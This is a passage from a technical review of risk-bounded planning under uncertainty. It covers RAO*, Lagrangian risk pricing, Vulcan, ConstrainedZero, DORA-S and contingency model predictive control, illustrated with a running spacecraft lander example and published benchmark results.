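Khonji and colleagues show that the planner can at least compute in advance what each choice contributes. An action's contribution after one history does not depend on what the agent would do after a different history, so a plan's value and risk are sums like those in the lander's table. Choosing a plan then resembles the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. An action's value and risk correspond to an item's value and weight, and the risk limit corresponds to the weight limit.

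With two descents to choose from, two readings give only four combinations to compare, but 50 readings give 2⁵⁰. Khonji and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for plans of only two steps and even when the agent sees the state perfectly. No algorithm can therefore solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The shared risk budget links the branches. Without it, short plans are easy because the agent can pick the best action in each branch separately.

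An approximate answer is much easier to compute. Khonji and colleagues round the values to limit the number of possible totals, then record the lowest risk at which the agent can reach each one. The resulting plan respects the risk limit and achieves at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the best value, for any $\epsilon$ the user chooses. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the tree and with $1/\epsilon$, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations per step, a ten-step tree contains about 700,000 actions.

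Much of the difficulty comes from requiring a deterministic plan. If random choices are allowed, finding the best plan on a given tree is a linear program, which standard solvers handle well. The planner proposed by Chatterjee and colleagues uses this approach. Another way to divide the risk limit is to penalize risk with a Lagrange multiplier.

### How RAO* searches

Santana and colleagues kept to deterministic plans and tried to avoid building most of the tree. RAO* stands for "risk-bounded AO*", as Santana (2016), in *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk*, explains. AO* is an older method for searching trees that alternate between the agent's choices and outcomes it does not control. The search runs roughly as follows:

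1. Start with a tree that contains only the initial belief.
2. Pick an unexplored belief that the best plan so far might reach. Add the actions available there and the beliefs that could follow each one.
3. Give each new belief two estimates. The value heuristic must be at least as high as the value of the best plan from there, and the risk heuristic must be no higher than the lowest possible execution risk.
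4. Discard any action that would put a following belief over its allowance, according to the risk estimates.
5. Carry the new estimates back toward the root, choosing the best remaining action at each belief. Return to step 2 unless the best plan has no unexplored beliefs left.

Both heuristics are deliberately optimistic. If the value heuristic were too low, the search might never explore the best branch, and if the risk heuristic were too high, the search might discard a plan that meets the risk limit.

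The simplest risk heuristic counts only the risk of being in a failed state now and ignores everything later. Since $r(b_j) \le \mathrm{er}(b_j)$ for every branch, any plan within the limit must satisfy

$$r(b_i) \le \frac{1}{q_i}\left(\frac{\Delta - r(b)}{1 - r(b)} - \sum_{j \ne i} q_j\, r(b_j)\right).$$

Multiplying both sides by $q_i$ gives the same inequality for every branch, which requires that the average of the immediate risks not exceed the remaining budget.

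Suppose the planner is evaluating a direct descent after "soft" and has not yet explored the branch after "firm". If it assigns zero risk to the unexplored branch, the risk allowed after "soft" is 3%/0.26, or 11.5%. The direct descent has a risk of 14.2%, so the planner can discard it without exploring the other branch.

### What the pruning test misses

Every plan within the limit passes the test, but so do some plans that break it. With a 4% limit, the allowance after "soft" would be 15.4%, and the direct descent would pass. Yet any plan that includes it would exceed the limit, because even a slow descent after "firm" brings the total to 4.42%. A better heuristic, which assumes that every descent carries at least a 1% risk, would lower the allowance to 12.5%, and the planner would discard the direct descent at once.

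Better heuristics do not remove the problem entirely. With a 4.5% budget, the test allows a direct descent after either reading if the planner assumes a slow descent after the other, but the two direct descents together have a risk of 4.8%. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that a planner using this test has to check the remaining actions again after pruning, which takes time. Their alternative has an exact pruning test, but it changes the requirement from a limit on an average over beliefs to a safety threshold for individual beliefs.

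Khonji and colleagues add that one can construct problems for which RAO* reports that no full-length plan exists, although one does. This is hard to reconcile with Santana and colleagues' description of RAO* as producing optimal policies. The shared budget is a likely cause, since an action that looks best in one branch may use up so much risk that another branch cannot continue. Khonji and colleagues let a plan end early for this reason, which is sensible if the agent has a safe way to stop. An underwater glider, for example, can float to the surface for collection at any time.

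Stopping the search early creates a different problem, because RAO* can then underestimate risk. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with a limit of 2/3 in which RAO* has explored five states but not a sixth. It assumes zero risk from the sixth state and estimates the total risk of its current plan at 1/4. Any deterministic plan that makes the same choice has a risk of 3/4, which is above the limit. More search would correct the estimate, but a robot may have to act before the search finishes.

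Their own planner works from the opposite direction, starting with the assumption that failure is certain and lowering this upper bound on risk as simulations find histories that end well. In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) instead use their threshold on beliefs to keep only safe actions in the search tree at every stage. When they remove an action, they also remove its contribution to the value estimates higher up, which would otherwise include rewards the agent can no longer get. The guarantee covers only the part of the tree explored so far.

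Ayton and Williams report that RAO* solves very large problems quickly when its heuristics are good, but that good heuristics are hard to design for an unfamiliar environment. In the worst case, RAO* recomputes the best policy every time it adds states and may go through every possible policy. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰²³ possible policies.

### From power grids to road traffic

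Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* in 2016 on power supply restoration and on planning for autonomous science agents. In power restoration, the operator has to reconnect customers after a fault without knowing which parts of the network are damaged, so the possible faults are the hidden cases. These demonstrations were useful, but they are ten years old and give little idea of what planners can handle now.

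*Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* then applies the approach to driving. It introduces an iterative version of RAO* that plans for one controlled car among several others, each of which may choose among different maneuvers. The planner prepares a library of maneuvers in advance and looks up suitable sequences while the car is driving. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) notes a limitation of the basic model, in which actions follow one another and have no duration, and describes work on adding durations.

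The model can also limit the risk of a low total reward, not just the risk of reaching a failed state such as a collision. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) lists chance constraints, with Santana and colleagues as an example, among three main approaches to risk, but describes them as a poor fit for a trader who cares about total losses. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the model can cover this case if each state also records the time and the reward collected so far, because "finished with less than the required total" then becomes a failed state like any other. This makes the set of states much larger.

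### What partial observation costs

Even the best division of a risk budget cannot give the agent information its sensors do not provide. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) measures the resulting loss on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent has to reach a goal quickly while limiting the time it spends in unsafe cells. It moves as intended 70% of the time and otherwise in a random direction. It observes one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", instead of its position, and 10% of the time the label is drawn at random.

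| Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Partial observation, with the limit | 3.43 | 0.684 |
| Partial observation, no limit | 3.90 | 1.302 |
| Full observation, with the limit | 4.16 | 0.692 |

Under a cost limit of 0.692, the partially observing agent, which could not see its position, earned about 18% less reward than the agent that could. The agent that could see its position earned more under this limit than the partially observing agent earned with no limit, and it incurred about half the cost. The partially observing agent was also more cautious, tending to leave some unsafe cells toward the edge of the grid instead of through the central corridor.

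Risk in this experiment is the expected number of steps in unsafe cells, with later steps counting for less, so 0.692 is not a failure probability and is not comparable to the lander's 3%. The 3.43 comes from an approximate solver. Zaccaria and colleagues mixed a policy that met the limit with one that broke it, much like the lander's coin flip, and kept a small statistical margin below the limit, so the best possible reward may be slightly higher and the true loss slightly smaller. The loss also depends on sensor quality. It is small in the lander example, where the best deterministic plan is worth 8.96 with radar and 9.2 with a perfect view of the ground.

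The agent in the grid comparison kept a full belief, based on everything it had observed. Zaccaria and colleagues also trained agents that remembered only recent observations and actions. After 10,000 rounds of training, the agent that used only its latest observation earned 1.60 and exceeded the cost limit by 0.68. An agent that remembered its last five observations and the four actions between them earned 3.33 and exceeded the limit by 0.24. Longer memory improved both figures because an agent with a short memory cannot distinguish histories that require different actions.

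## Putting a price on risk to find the best division

With radar, the lander can divide its 3% risk budget between two possible readings. Descending slowly whichever reading it gets uses 1 percentage point of that budget and is worth 6. For each reading, the lander can instead descend directly, which adds both value and risk.

| Upgrade to a direct descent | Added value | Added risk | Value per unit of probability |
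|---|---|---|---|
| After "firm" | 2.96 | 0.38 points | 779 |
| After "soft" | 1.04 | 3.42 points | 30.4 |

A ratio of 779 per unit of probability means 7.79 units of value for each percentage point of risk. The direct descent is worth 4 more than the slow one after either reading, so the ratio depends only on how much more often the direct descent crashes, which is 0.51 percentage points more after "firm" and 13.2 more after "soft". How often each reading occurs doesn't affect the ratio, because a rare reading reduces the added value and the added risk by the same factor.

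The best division allocates risk first to the upgrade that gains the most value per point. The "firm" upgrade uses 0.38 of the 2 available points, leaving 1.62. The full "soft" upgrade needs 3.42, so the lander descends directly after only 1.62/3.42, or 47.4%, of "soft" readings. This is the randomized plan from the previous section, with a value of 9.45. Moving 0.1 points of risk from "firm" to "soft" would gain 0.03 units of value after "soft" readings and lose 0.78 after "firm" ones.

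Economists would recognize this as the problem of dividing a scarce resource. Ono and colleagues explain in their paper on the automated aircraft that they chose the name "risk allocation" because of this resemblance.

### Deriving the price

Let $x_o$ be the probability of a direct descent after reading $o$, let $v_o$ and $c_o$ be the value and risk that the upgrade adds, and let $B$ be the budget left after the slow descents. The planner has to maximize $\sum_o v_o x_o$ while keeping $\sum_o c_o x_o \le B$. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ replaces the limit with a charge for risk:

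$$L(x,\lambda) = \sum_o v_o x_o + \lambda\Big(B - \sum_o c_o x_o\Big) = \lambda B + \sum_o (v_o - \lambda c_o)\,x_o.$$

The last sum has a separate term for each reading, so the planner can decide each branch separately. It takes an upgrade if $v_o/c_o$ is above $\lambda$ and declines it if the ratio is below $\lambda$. If the two are equal, any probability of taking the upgrade is equally good. The right $\lambda$ is the one at which the chosen upgrades can use exactly $B$, or zero if the budget covers every upgrade. For the lander, $\lambda$ is 30.4.

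To see that the resulting plan $x^*$ is the best one, compare it with any other plan $x$ within the limit. Since $x$ uses at most $B$, the charge term cannot be negative, and

$$\sum_o v_o x_o \;\le\; L(x,\lambda) \;\le\; L(x^*,\lambda) \;=\; \sum_o v_o x^*_o.$$

The final equality holds because $x^*$ spends the whole budget, which makes its charge term zero.

The multiplier is the price of risk: the value that a little more budget would add, per unit of probability. Raising the lander's limit from 3% to 3.1% would add 0.03 units of value. The price depends on the limit:

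| Risk budget | Price of risk | Best value | Best value without randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 779 | 7.56 | 6 |
| 3% | 30.4 | 9.45 | 8.96 |
| 4.5% | 30.4 | 9.91 | 8.96 |
| 5% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

This price works like the fixed penalty for crashes in the first section, except that the planner computes it from the risk limit. If every descent became twice as valuable, the price would double and the lander would take the same risks.

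A common price can also divide risk among several vehicles. Suppose a second lander has no radar, and the two share a limit of 6% on the sum of their crash probabilities. If each were given 3%, the price would be 30.4 for the lander with radar and 105.3 for the other, so moving risk to the lander without radar raises the total value. The best division gives 1.38% to the lander with radar and 4.62% to the other. This raises the total value from 17.56 to 18.77, but the lander without radar now carries more than three times the other's risk.

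Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, use this idea to plan paths for several robots at once. Under their WALRIS strategy, each robot weighs path length against risk at a shared price, which balances the robots' combined demand for risk against the budget. A faster strategy, EQUIRIS, moves unused risk allowance to robots that cannot find a path within their share. Both strategies measure risk by summing learned estimates along each path, so the total is not necessarily a calibrated probability of failure. If a plan gives one robot too much risk, they suggest lowering the total budget, which seems crude because it can also force the other robots to take detours.

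### Why the best plan may need a coin flip

Without randomness, the lander's best plan is "direct only after firm" from a limit of 1.38% until the limit reaches 4.8%, so raising the limit within that range doesn't help. At a limit of 3%, the lander leaves 1.62 percentage points of allowed risk unused and gives up 0.49 units of value, or about 5%. Randomizing lets it use some of that risk by following a riskier, higher-value plan part of the time.

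When each branch offers two choices, the planner needs to choose at random in at most one branch. The planner adds upgrades in order of their ratios and reaches the risk limit partway through one of them. Banning randomness therefore loses at most the value of that one upgrade. If a better instrument gave fifty different readings, each upgrade would usually be small, and so would the loss. The lander without radar has only one branch, and the ban lowers its value from 8.1 to 6. Chatterjee and colleagues are right that the loss has no general bound, because a single upgrade can account for nearly all of the value.

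The lander's operators can flip the coin before the descent. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, use mixed policies, in which one complete deterministic plan is chosen at random before the start and followed throughout. Two such plans are enough, as with the mixtures in the first section. The operators could load "always direct" with probability 47.4% and "direct only after firm" otherwise, with the same risk and value as before.

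This answers some of the practical objections to randomness, since the operators would know before launch which rule the lander will follow. But it makes the safety objection more awkward, because the operators themselves would have seen the result of the coin flip.

### Finding the price by dynamic programming

The lander has only two ratios to compare. In a problem with millions of states, the planner cannot list all the upgrades, but it can guess a price, find the best plan at that price, and see how much risk the plan takes. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, turn this into an algorithm:

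1. Choose a price $\lambda$.
2. Charge $\lambda$ for every time step that the vehicle spends in a forbidden state, and find the plan with the lowest total cost by dynamic programming, which works backward from the last step.
3. Compute the plan's risk. If it is above the limit, raise the price. If it is below the limit, lower the price.
4. Stop when the remaining range of prices is narrow enough, and return the plan from the upper end of the range, which meets the limit.

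Suppose the planner starts with a price range from 0 to 1,000 for the lander and halves it after each guess. At prices of 500, 250, 125, 62.5 and 31.25, the best plan is "direct only after firm", with 1.38% risk. At 15.6, it is "always direct", with 4.8% risk. Further guesses converge on 30.4, but none produces a plan with exactly 3% risk, because the risk jumps between 1.38% and 4.8% at that price.

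The planner can still bound its loss, because no plan within the limit, randomized or not, can beat the returned plan by more than the price of risk times the unused part of the limit. For the lander, this bound is 30.4 × 1.62%, or 0.49, which equals the gap between 8.96 and 9.45.

Ono and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated Mars landing, using real terrain with four million possible positions at each stage. The spacecraft corrects its course three times, by up to 3,000, 20 and 6 meters, and each correction has a random error. The algorithm tries to minimize the distance the rover must then drive to reach its science targets.

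| Risk limit | Price (meters per unit of probability) | Risk of the plan | Reported driving distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 0.990% | 637.81 m |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 0.016% | 644.82 m |
| 0.01% | 910.5 | 0.0094% | 645.54 m |

At the 1% limit, another 0.1 percentage points of risk would save about 0.7 meters of driving. This rate prices the certain loss of the spacecraft at about 725 meters of driving. The price can be far below what the spacecraft is worth because the limit controls the risk.

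The plan for the 0.1% limit has a risk of only 0.016%, about a sixth of what the limit allows. As the price of risk rises past roughly 800, the best place to aim jumps from one science target to another, where the drive is longer but there are fewer obstacles, and no price gives a risk in between. The mixture of two Mars landing plans in the first section fills a gap of this kind, and its safer plan also has a risk of 0.016%.

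The distance reported for that limit, 644.82 meters, is probably a lower bound on distance rather than the length of the plan itself. The later study of mixtures gives 645.49 meters for a plan with 0.016% risk. The difference of 0.67 meters matches the algorithm's error bound, 801 × 0.084%. Only the best mixture reaches the lower bound, with an average of 644.8 meters. If the reported figure is a mistake, it matters little, since the distances differ by about 0.1%.

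With randomly placed science targets and a 0.1% risk limit, the search took an average of 188 seconds and 16 price guesses on a desktop computer of the time. The spacecraft would not have to repeat the search, because operators can compute the policy in advance and store it as a table.

Adding a penalty for every time step spent in a forbidden state also uses the union bound. On a separate path-planning map, Ono and colleagues measured how much of the limit this leaves unused. With a 1% limit, the plan's computed risk was 0.95%, and it failed in 0.81% of 10,000 simulated runs. The gap between 1% and 0.95% comes from jumps in risk and from stopping the price search early, and the gap between 0.95% and 0.81% comes from the union bound. Both gaps are small enough to ignore in most applications.

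The algorithm can also compare mission designs. In a lunar landing example with a 10% risk limit, a transfer of at most 10 days brings the spacecraft in at 40 degrees above the horizon, and the expected drive is 676.5 meters. Allowing up to 100 days makes a 73-degree arrival possible. The steeper approach shrinks the area in which the spacecraft may land, which reduces the expected drive to 648.5 meters under the same risk limit.

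Schmid and colleagues remove the union bound by adding one bit to the state, which records whether the system has been safe so far. The planner adds a reward of $\lambda$ if the bit is still "safe" at the end, so each failed run counts once. They also search for the price by repeated halving. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) instead finds the best price with a linear program. Actions chosen from that program's value estimates can be poor, so a second linear program is needed to recover the correct ones.

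Schmid and colleagues warn that exact optimization can produce "controversial" behavior. If every safe action has a high cost, the optimal policy may choose an action that will probably violate the safety requirement. In their model the system keeps running after a violation, and once the bit is set to "unsafe" the policy minimizes cost alone, because it has no safety reward left to lose. A designer who cares how badly or how often the system fails would have to include that in the cost.

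All these methods assume the agent observes its state. A planner can apply them to hidden cases by treating each belief as a state, as in the lander example, but the number of beliefs grows quickly with the length of the plan.

### Vulcan: a separate test for each history

Ayton and Williams's planner, Vulcan, avoids searching for a price. It takes a risk-bounding function $\Delta(x)$, which gives the highest acceptable failure probability for a plan with expected reward $x$. The function must not decrease as $x$ grows, and it must be concave, so each additional unit of reward justifies no more extra risk than the one before. A constant limit is a special case.

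Vulcan unlinks the branches by replacing the limit on total risk with a test on each history $h$. If the agent takes actions with failure probabilities $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and survives them all, its chance of surviving was $S = \prod_i (1 - r_i)$. The history passes if

$$\frac{1-S}{S} \le \Delta(f(h)),$$

where $f(h)$ is, in the recommended version, the sum of the expected rewards of the actions taken. Histories that end in failure score zero and pass automatically. Dividing by $S$ makes up for those zeros: after a single action with risk $r$, the agent survives with probability $1-r$ and scores $r/(1-r)$, which averages to $r$. In general, the average score over all histories equals the plan's execution risk. If every history passes, the plan's risk is therefore at most the average of the limits, and because $\Delta$ is concave, that average is no higher than the limit at the average reward.

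A direct descent after "firm" scores 1.54% and a slow one after "soft" scores 1.01%, so both pass a constant 3% limit. A direct descent after "soft" scores 16.5% and fails. The test therefore leads to the best deterministic plan, but no branch can use risk that another leaves unused. With a 5% limit, "always direct" would be permitted and worth 10, but the test would still reject it, leaving Vulcan with a plan worth 8.96.

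Vulcan is faster because it can check each history alone, which lets it use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that samples possible futures and concentrates on promising actions. When a sampled history fails the test, Vulcan deletes the last action in that history. If no actions remain at that point, it also deletes the action that led there. At the end, it checks outcomes of the chosen plan that it has not yet sampled.

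One test used three slot machines with uncertain payouts, where every play had a small chance of ending the game. For ten plays and a risk limit of 1.25%, RAO* took 3,516 seconds to find the best deterministic plan. Vulcan reliably found a complete plan in 310 seconds, 11.3 times faster, with 1.2% less reward on average. For games of up to seven plays, RAO* was about twice as fast as Vulcan. If Vulcan is stopped early, it may return a plan that meets the limit only in the part of the problem searched so far, and its reward estimates for such plans tend to be too high.

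In a larger test, a simulated vehicle had to collect measurements among obstacles. It made nine moves, each with eight possible directions and four possible measurements, so there were about 3.5 × 10¹³ histories. Vulcan produced a plan in 180 seconds. In the sampled outcomes, the vehicle passed through a narrow gap between obstacles only when its measurements so far were high enough to justify the danger.

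### ConstrainedZero: learned estimates of failure

Moss and colleagues designed ConstrainedZero for problems where the agent cannot see its state. A neural network takes a summary of the belief and estimates the value, the most promising actions and the probability of failure. The planner trains the network on simulated runs, then uses it to guide a tree search. For each action it combines the immediate risk $p$ with the network's estimate $p'$ of later risk:

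$$p + \delta(1-p)\,p'.$$

With $\delta = 1$, this has the same form as the recursion for execution risk in the previous section. A smaller $\delta$ gives later failures less weight, so the result can fall below the true probability of failure.

The search prefers actions whose estimated risk is below a threshold, which starts at the target $\Delta_0$. When the search evaluates an action whose risk is above the current threshold, the planner raises the threshold by $\eta(1-\Delta_0)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Otherwise it lowers the threshold by $\eta\Delta_0$. It also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest risk estimates among the actions tried, so at least one action is always available. When choosing an action, the planner uses the target or the adapted threshold, whichever is higher, so adaptation can only loosen the requirement.

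Surprisingly, the looser rule produced far safer behavior in tests of 100 runs each:

| Task | Target | Failures with adaptation | Failures with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a position from noisy readings | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Avoiding another aircraft | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Storing carbon dioxide underground | 5% | 5% | 69% |

Moss and colleagues trained each version separately, so the difference between them includes what the networks learned. Poor early risk estimates are a likely cause. If every action is above a fixed threshold, the search scores them all zero and cannot favor the safest. With an adaptive threshold, some action still qualifies, so the network can learn from a sensible choice.

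These results are good evidence that adaptation helps, but weak evidence that the planner meets a 1% limit. A system with a true failure rate of 3% would fail at most once in 100 runs about a fifth of the time. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that approximations may push the result away from the target, even though the update rule they borrowed has a convergence proof.

### DORA-S: adjusting the price after every trip

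A robot that repeats a task can learn the price of risk from its own failures. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, from August 2026, introduces DORA-S for a simulated warehouse robot that can take a short but risky route through an area where people are working or a long detour. A standard shortest-path algorithm chooses the route. The cost of each step is its estimated travel cost plus $\lambda$, the price of risk, times $-\log(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the estimated probability of contact with a person. Adding the $-\log(1-\hat p)$ terms along a route gives the negative logarithm of the chance of completing it without contact.

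After trip $k$, the robot updates its price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \frac{300}{\sqrt{k}}\,(\text{contact}_k - \Delta),$$

where $\text{contact}_k$ is 1 if there was contact and 0 otherwise, and the price must stay between 0 and 300. With a 10% budget, a contact on trip 100 raises the price by 27 and a safe trip lowers it by 3. These changes balance when one trip in ten ends in contact. The rule resembles ConstrainedZero's update but works in the opposite direction, since bad news makes the robot more cautious.

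Over 800 trips in each of ten simulated warehouses, the average contact rate followed the budget closely. It was 26.8% with a 30% budget and 1.1% with a 2% budget, compared with 30.7% without a limit. Tightening the budget from 30% to 2% raised the average cost of a trip by about half, from 22.41 to 33.99.

At budgets of 20% and 10%, DORA-S also had a lower cost (25.49) than the best deterministic policy within the limit (29.35). This warehouse has no route with a contact rate near 15%, so a deterministic robot must take a much longer and safer one. DORA-S alternates between routes as its price on risk rises and falls, which has nearly the same effect as the lander's coin flip.

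The robot meets its budget only on average over time, and at intermediate budgets it could exceed the budget in individual warehouses. That may be acceptable for minor delays over thousands of trips, but a lander makes only one descent, so it has no later trips on which to raise the price it puts on risk. The robot also always knows where it is. If it could not tell which case it was in, the shortest-path search would probably need a map of beliefs instead of locations. The paper leaves partial observability to future work.

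## Acting before the contingencies can be told apart

A car approaching an intersection often has to choose its speed before it knows whether an oncoming car will yield. Planning over beliefs, as in a POMDP, soon produces a tree too large to search several times a second, so planners for driving usually reduce the problem to a short list of hidden cases, such as "yields" and "does not yield", and compute one trajectory for each. All the trajectories must start the same way, because the car receives the same signals in every case until the other driver does something that distinguishes the cases.

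The plan then looks like a tree with one trunk and a few branches. The trunk consists of the shared first moves, the actions that a plan must have in common across hidden cases until an observation separates them. The branching time is the moment from which the trajectories may differ. In a review of these methods, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, write the constraint as

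$$u_k^{b} = u_k^{b'} \quad \text{for all } k < \tau(b,b'),$$

where $u_k^b$ is the control at time step $k$ on branch $b$, and $\tau(b,b')$ is the first time at which the available information distinguishes branches $b$ and $b'$. A POMDP policy satisfies this automatically, because it picks actions from observations. A planner that computes a separate trajectory for each case has to impose it. Otherwise the plan would be "accelerate if the other car is going to yield, brake if it isn't" from the first instant.

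Most of these planners use model predictive control, in which the car plans a few seconds ahead, carries out only the first control, and then plans again with new observations. The version with a trunk and branches is called branch or contingency model predictive control. The car never follows a whole branch of any plan, but the branches affect what it does now because they determine which first moves leave a safe way out of every case. For example, a car can keep its speed for now if it will still be able to brake two seconds from now.

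In *RACP*, Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit at a simulated T-junction with two other cars. Their planner minimizes the cost of the trunk plus the average cost of the branches, weighted by the probability of each case, so the trunk favors the more likely cases. It updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes the other cars.

| Planner | Distance covered | Collision rate |
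|---|---|---|
| One trajectory, safe in every case | 83.2 m | 0% |
| Trunk and branches | 91.3 m | 0% |
| One trajectory, most likely case only | 96.6 m | 3.94% |

In a separate overtaking test, the planner with one trajectory for every case never completed the maneuver.

### When to branch

The branching time is a guess about when information will arrive. Suppose the lander's radar gives its reading at an altitude of 500 meters. The lander can begin either descent at any altitude down to that point, but it cannot switch afterward.

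If the planner sets the branching point at 1,000 meters, it produces the plan "direct on firm ground, slow on soft ground", with a computed value of 9.2 and a computed risk of 1%. But the lander has no reading at that height, so it cannot tell which branch to take. If it takes the branch for the likelier ground, it descends directly every time and crashes 4.8% of the time. If the planner sets the branching point at touchdown, it must choose one descent that is safe on both kinds of ground, so the lander descends slowly for a value of 6. Waiting for the reading would have been worth 8.96.

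Even branching at exactly 500 meters leaves a small error if the planner then treats the case as certain, as many contingency planners do. The radar is wrong 10% of the time, so the plan with a calculated risk of 1% actually has a risk of 1.38%.

Mustafa and colleagues looked for the same effects at their junction, with 100 runs for each branching time from 0.2 seconds up to the full 5-second planning horizon. At 5 seconds there are no branches left and the advantage over a single trajectory disappeared. Earlier branching made the car faster, but the highest risk it took also rose. With a branching time of 2.0 seconds or less, the planner could not find a trajectory within its 5% risk limit, and the car had to fall back on the least risky one available. (Risk here is a score that multiplies the probability of a collision by its severity, and the limit applies to the worst single moment, so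 the 5% is not a failure probability for the whole trip.)

A car that replans constantly can get by with a rough guess of the branching time. With the branching time fixed at 2.4 seconds, the car covered 91.3 meters, against 91.7 for an "oracle" that used the time when the car's beliefs actually settled. Two rules that re-estimated the branching time at every step did slightly worse, at 89.9 and 88.8 meters. I would not conclude much from that difference, since Mustafa and colleagues justified the 2.4-second value with tests on this same junction. Zheng and colleagues warn that a fixed branching time cannot adapt when the uncertainty changes, and may make the car either too cautious or too slow to react.

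### Dividing risk by the probability of each case

A fixed rule applies the whole risk limit to each hidden case separately, as Ren and colleagues do in their simulations. A weighted rule limits only the probability-weighted average risk across the cases. If two cases have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the limit is 5%, an agent that fails 1% of the time in the likely case can fail 41% of the time in the unlikely one, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%.

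Under Gaussian noise, the fixed rule requires a margin of 1.64 standard deviations in both cases. Allowing a 1% risk in the likely case and 41% in the unlikely one raises the likely case's margin to 2.33 and cuts the unlikely one's to 0.23. Moving risk the other way achieves little, because even allowing no risk in the unlikely case would raise the limit for the likely one only from 5% to 5.6%.

The weighted rule is most useful when one action has to work in several cases. Suppose the lander must pass the ridge with at most a 1% chance of hitting it, and its position error again has a standard deviation of 10 meters. There is a 90% chance that the ridge ends where the map shows and a 10% chance that it extends 15 meters farther.

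| Situation | Distance from the mapped edge | Failure if the map is right | Failure if the ridge extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander can tell in time | 23.3 m or 38.3 m | 1% | 1% |
| Cannot tell, same limit in each case | 38.3 m | below 0.01% | 1% |
| Cannot tell, limit on the average | 28.9 m | 0.19% | 8.2% |

Applying the same risk limit in each case makes the lander fly as if the ridge always extended, and it uses only about a tenth of the allowed risk. The weighted rule brings the lander 9.4 meters closer.

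If the lander can tell the contingencies apart in time and wants to fly as close as possible on average, equal limits are best. Allowing one more point of risk at the extended ridge uses only 0.1 points of the budget, but the smaller clearance also helps only a tenth of the time, so the two effects cancel. When the lander cannot tell them apart, the smaller clearance helps on every flight and still uses only 0.1 points. Unequal limits can also help in separate branches if safety is much harder to achieve in one of them.

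The drawback is the 8.2% in the last row. It would exceed a limit on each hidden case, and it depends on the 0.1 being correct.

### Choosing the division and the controls together

The best division of risk and the best controls depend on each other. Nair, Lee and colleagues (2023) solve for both at once in *Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving with Uncertain, Multi-modal Predictions*. Their plans contain feedback laws that adjust the car's controls according to where the other vehicles actually go. After the branching time, these laws differ from case to case.

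For hidden case $j$ with probability $p_j$, let $\epsilon_j$ be the permitted failure probability and $\eta_j = \Phi^{-1}(1-\epsilon_j)$ the margin in standard deviations. In simplified form, the planner needs

$$\text{clearance}_j \ge \eta_j\,\sigma_j(K_j) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j p_j\,\Phi(\eta_j) \ge 1-\epsilon,$$

where $\sigma_j(K_j)$ is the spread that remains under the feedback gains $K_j$. The first condition multiplies two unknowns, as in covariance steering, so the problem is not convex. Nair and colleagues make it convex in three steps:

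1. For gains that only one case uses, the planner treats the product $\eta_j K_j$ as a single unknown and recovers the gains afterward by dividing.
2. This does not work for gains on the trunk, because all cases share them while each case has its own $\eta_j$. The planner instead requires the condition to hold with the multiplier on those gains set to zero, and again with it set to its maximum. By convexity, the condition then holds for every value in between.
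3. The planner replaces the curve $\Phi$ with a few straight lines that never rise above it.

The last two steps can rule out acceptable plans, but they never allow one that breaks the limit under the model. The method also caps the failure probability at 50% in every case, since $\Phi$ has the required curvature only above zero. A limit on the average alone has no such cap, so with a 5% budget, a case with a probability of 2% could fail every time.

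Nair and colleagues tested the planner in a driving simulator with a 2% limit and 50 starting conditions for each maneuver. They recorded how often the planner found a permitted plan.

| Planner | Left turn: solved | Left turn: time | Lane change: solved | Lane change: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One control sequence, equal limits | 81.14% | 13.6 ms | 82.55% | 35.6 ms |
| Feedback and branches, equal limits | 98.37% | 31.5 ms | 96.08% | 325 ms |
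| Feedback and branches, optimized limits | 99.88% | 39.9 ms | 98.76% | 397 ms |

Most of the improvement comes from letting the plan respond to what happens. Optimizing the limits adds a smaller gain, reducing the share of unsolved problems from 1.63% to 0.12% in the left turn and from 3.92% to 1.24% in the lane change. That reduction still matters because a car without a permitted plan has to improvise. Sideways jerk in the lane change also fell by about a third, while travel times barely changed.

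The 2% limit applies separately to each of the other vehicles at each time step, so over ten steps with one vehicle, the union bound guarantees only that the total risk is at most 20%.

Nair and colleagues also drove a real car on a test site among two simulated vehicles. The full method completed a lane change, while the planner with one control sequence reached a point where it had no permitted plans left. This comparison cannot separate the effect of risk allocation from that of feedback. In another test, they varied the probability that the vehicle ahead would stay in its lane. The car left more room to the side when that probability was 10% than when it was 90%. A weighted limit should produce this behavior, but the planner also weights its costs by the same probabilities, so the limit may not be the only cause.

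### Equal limits and a single shared step

*Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the limits equal, with a 5% budget, and relies on branching alone. The trajectories in its contingency planner have to agree only for the first half-second step.

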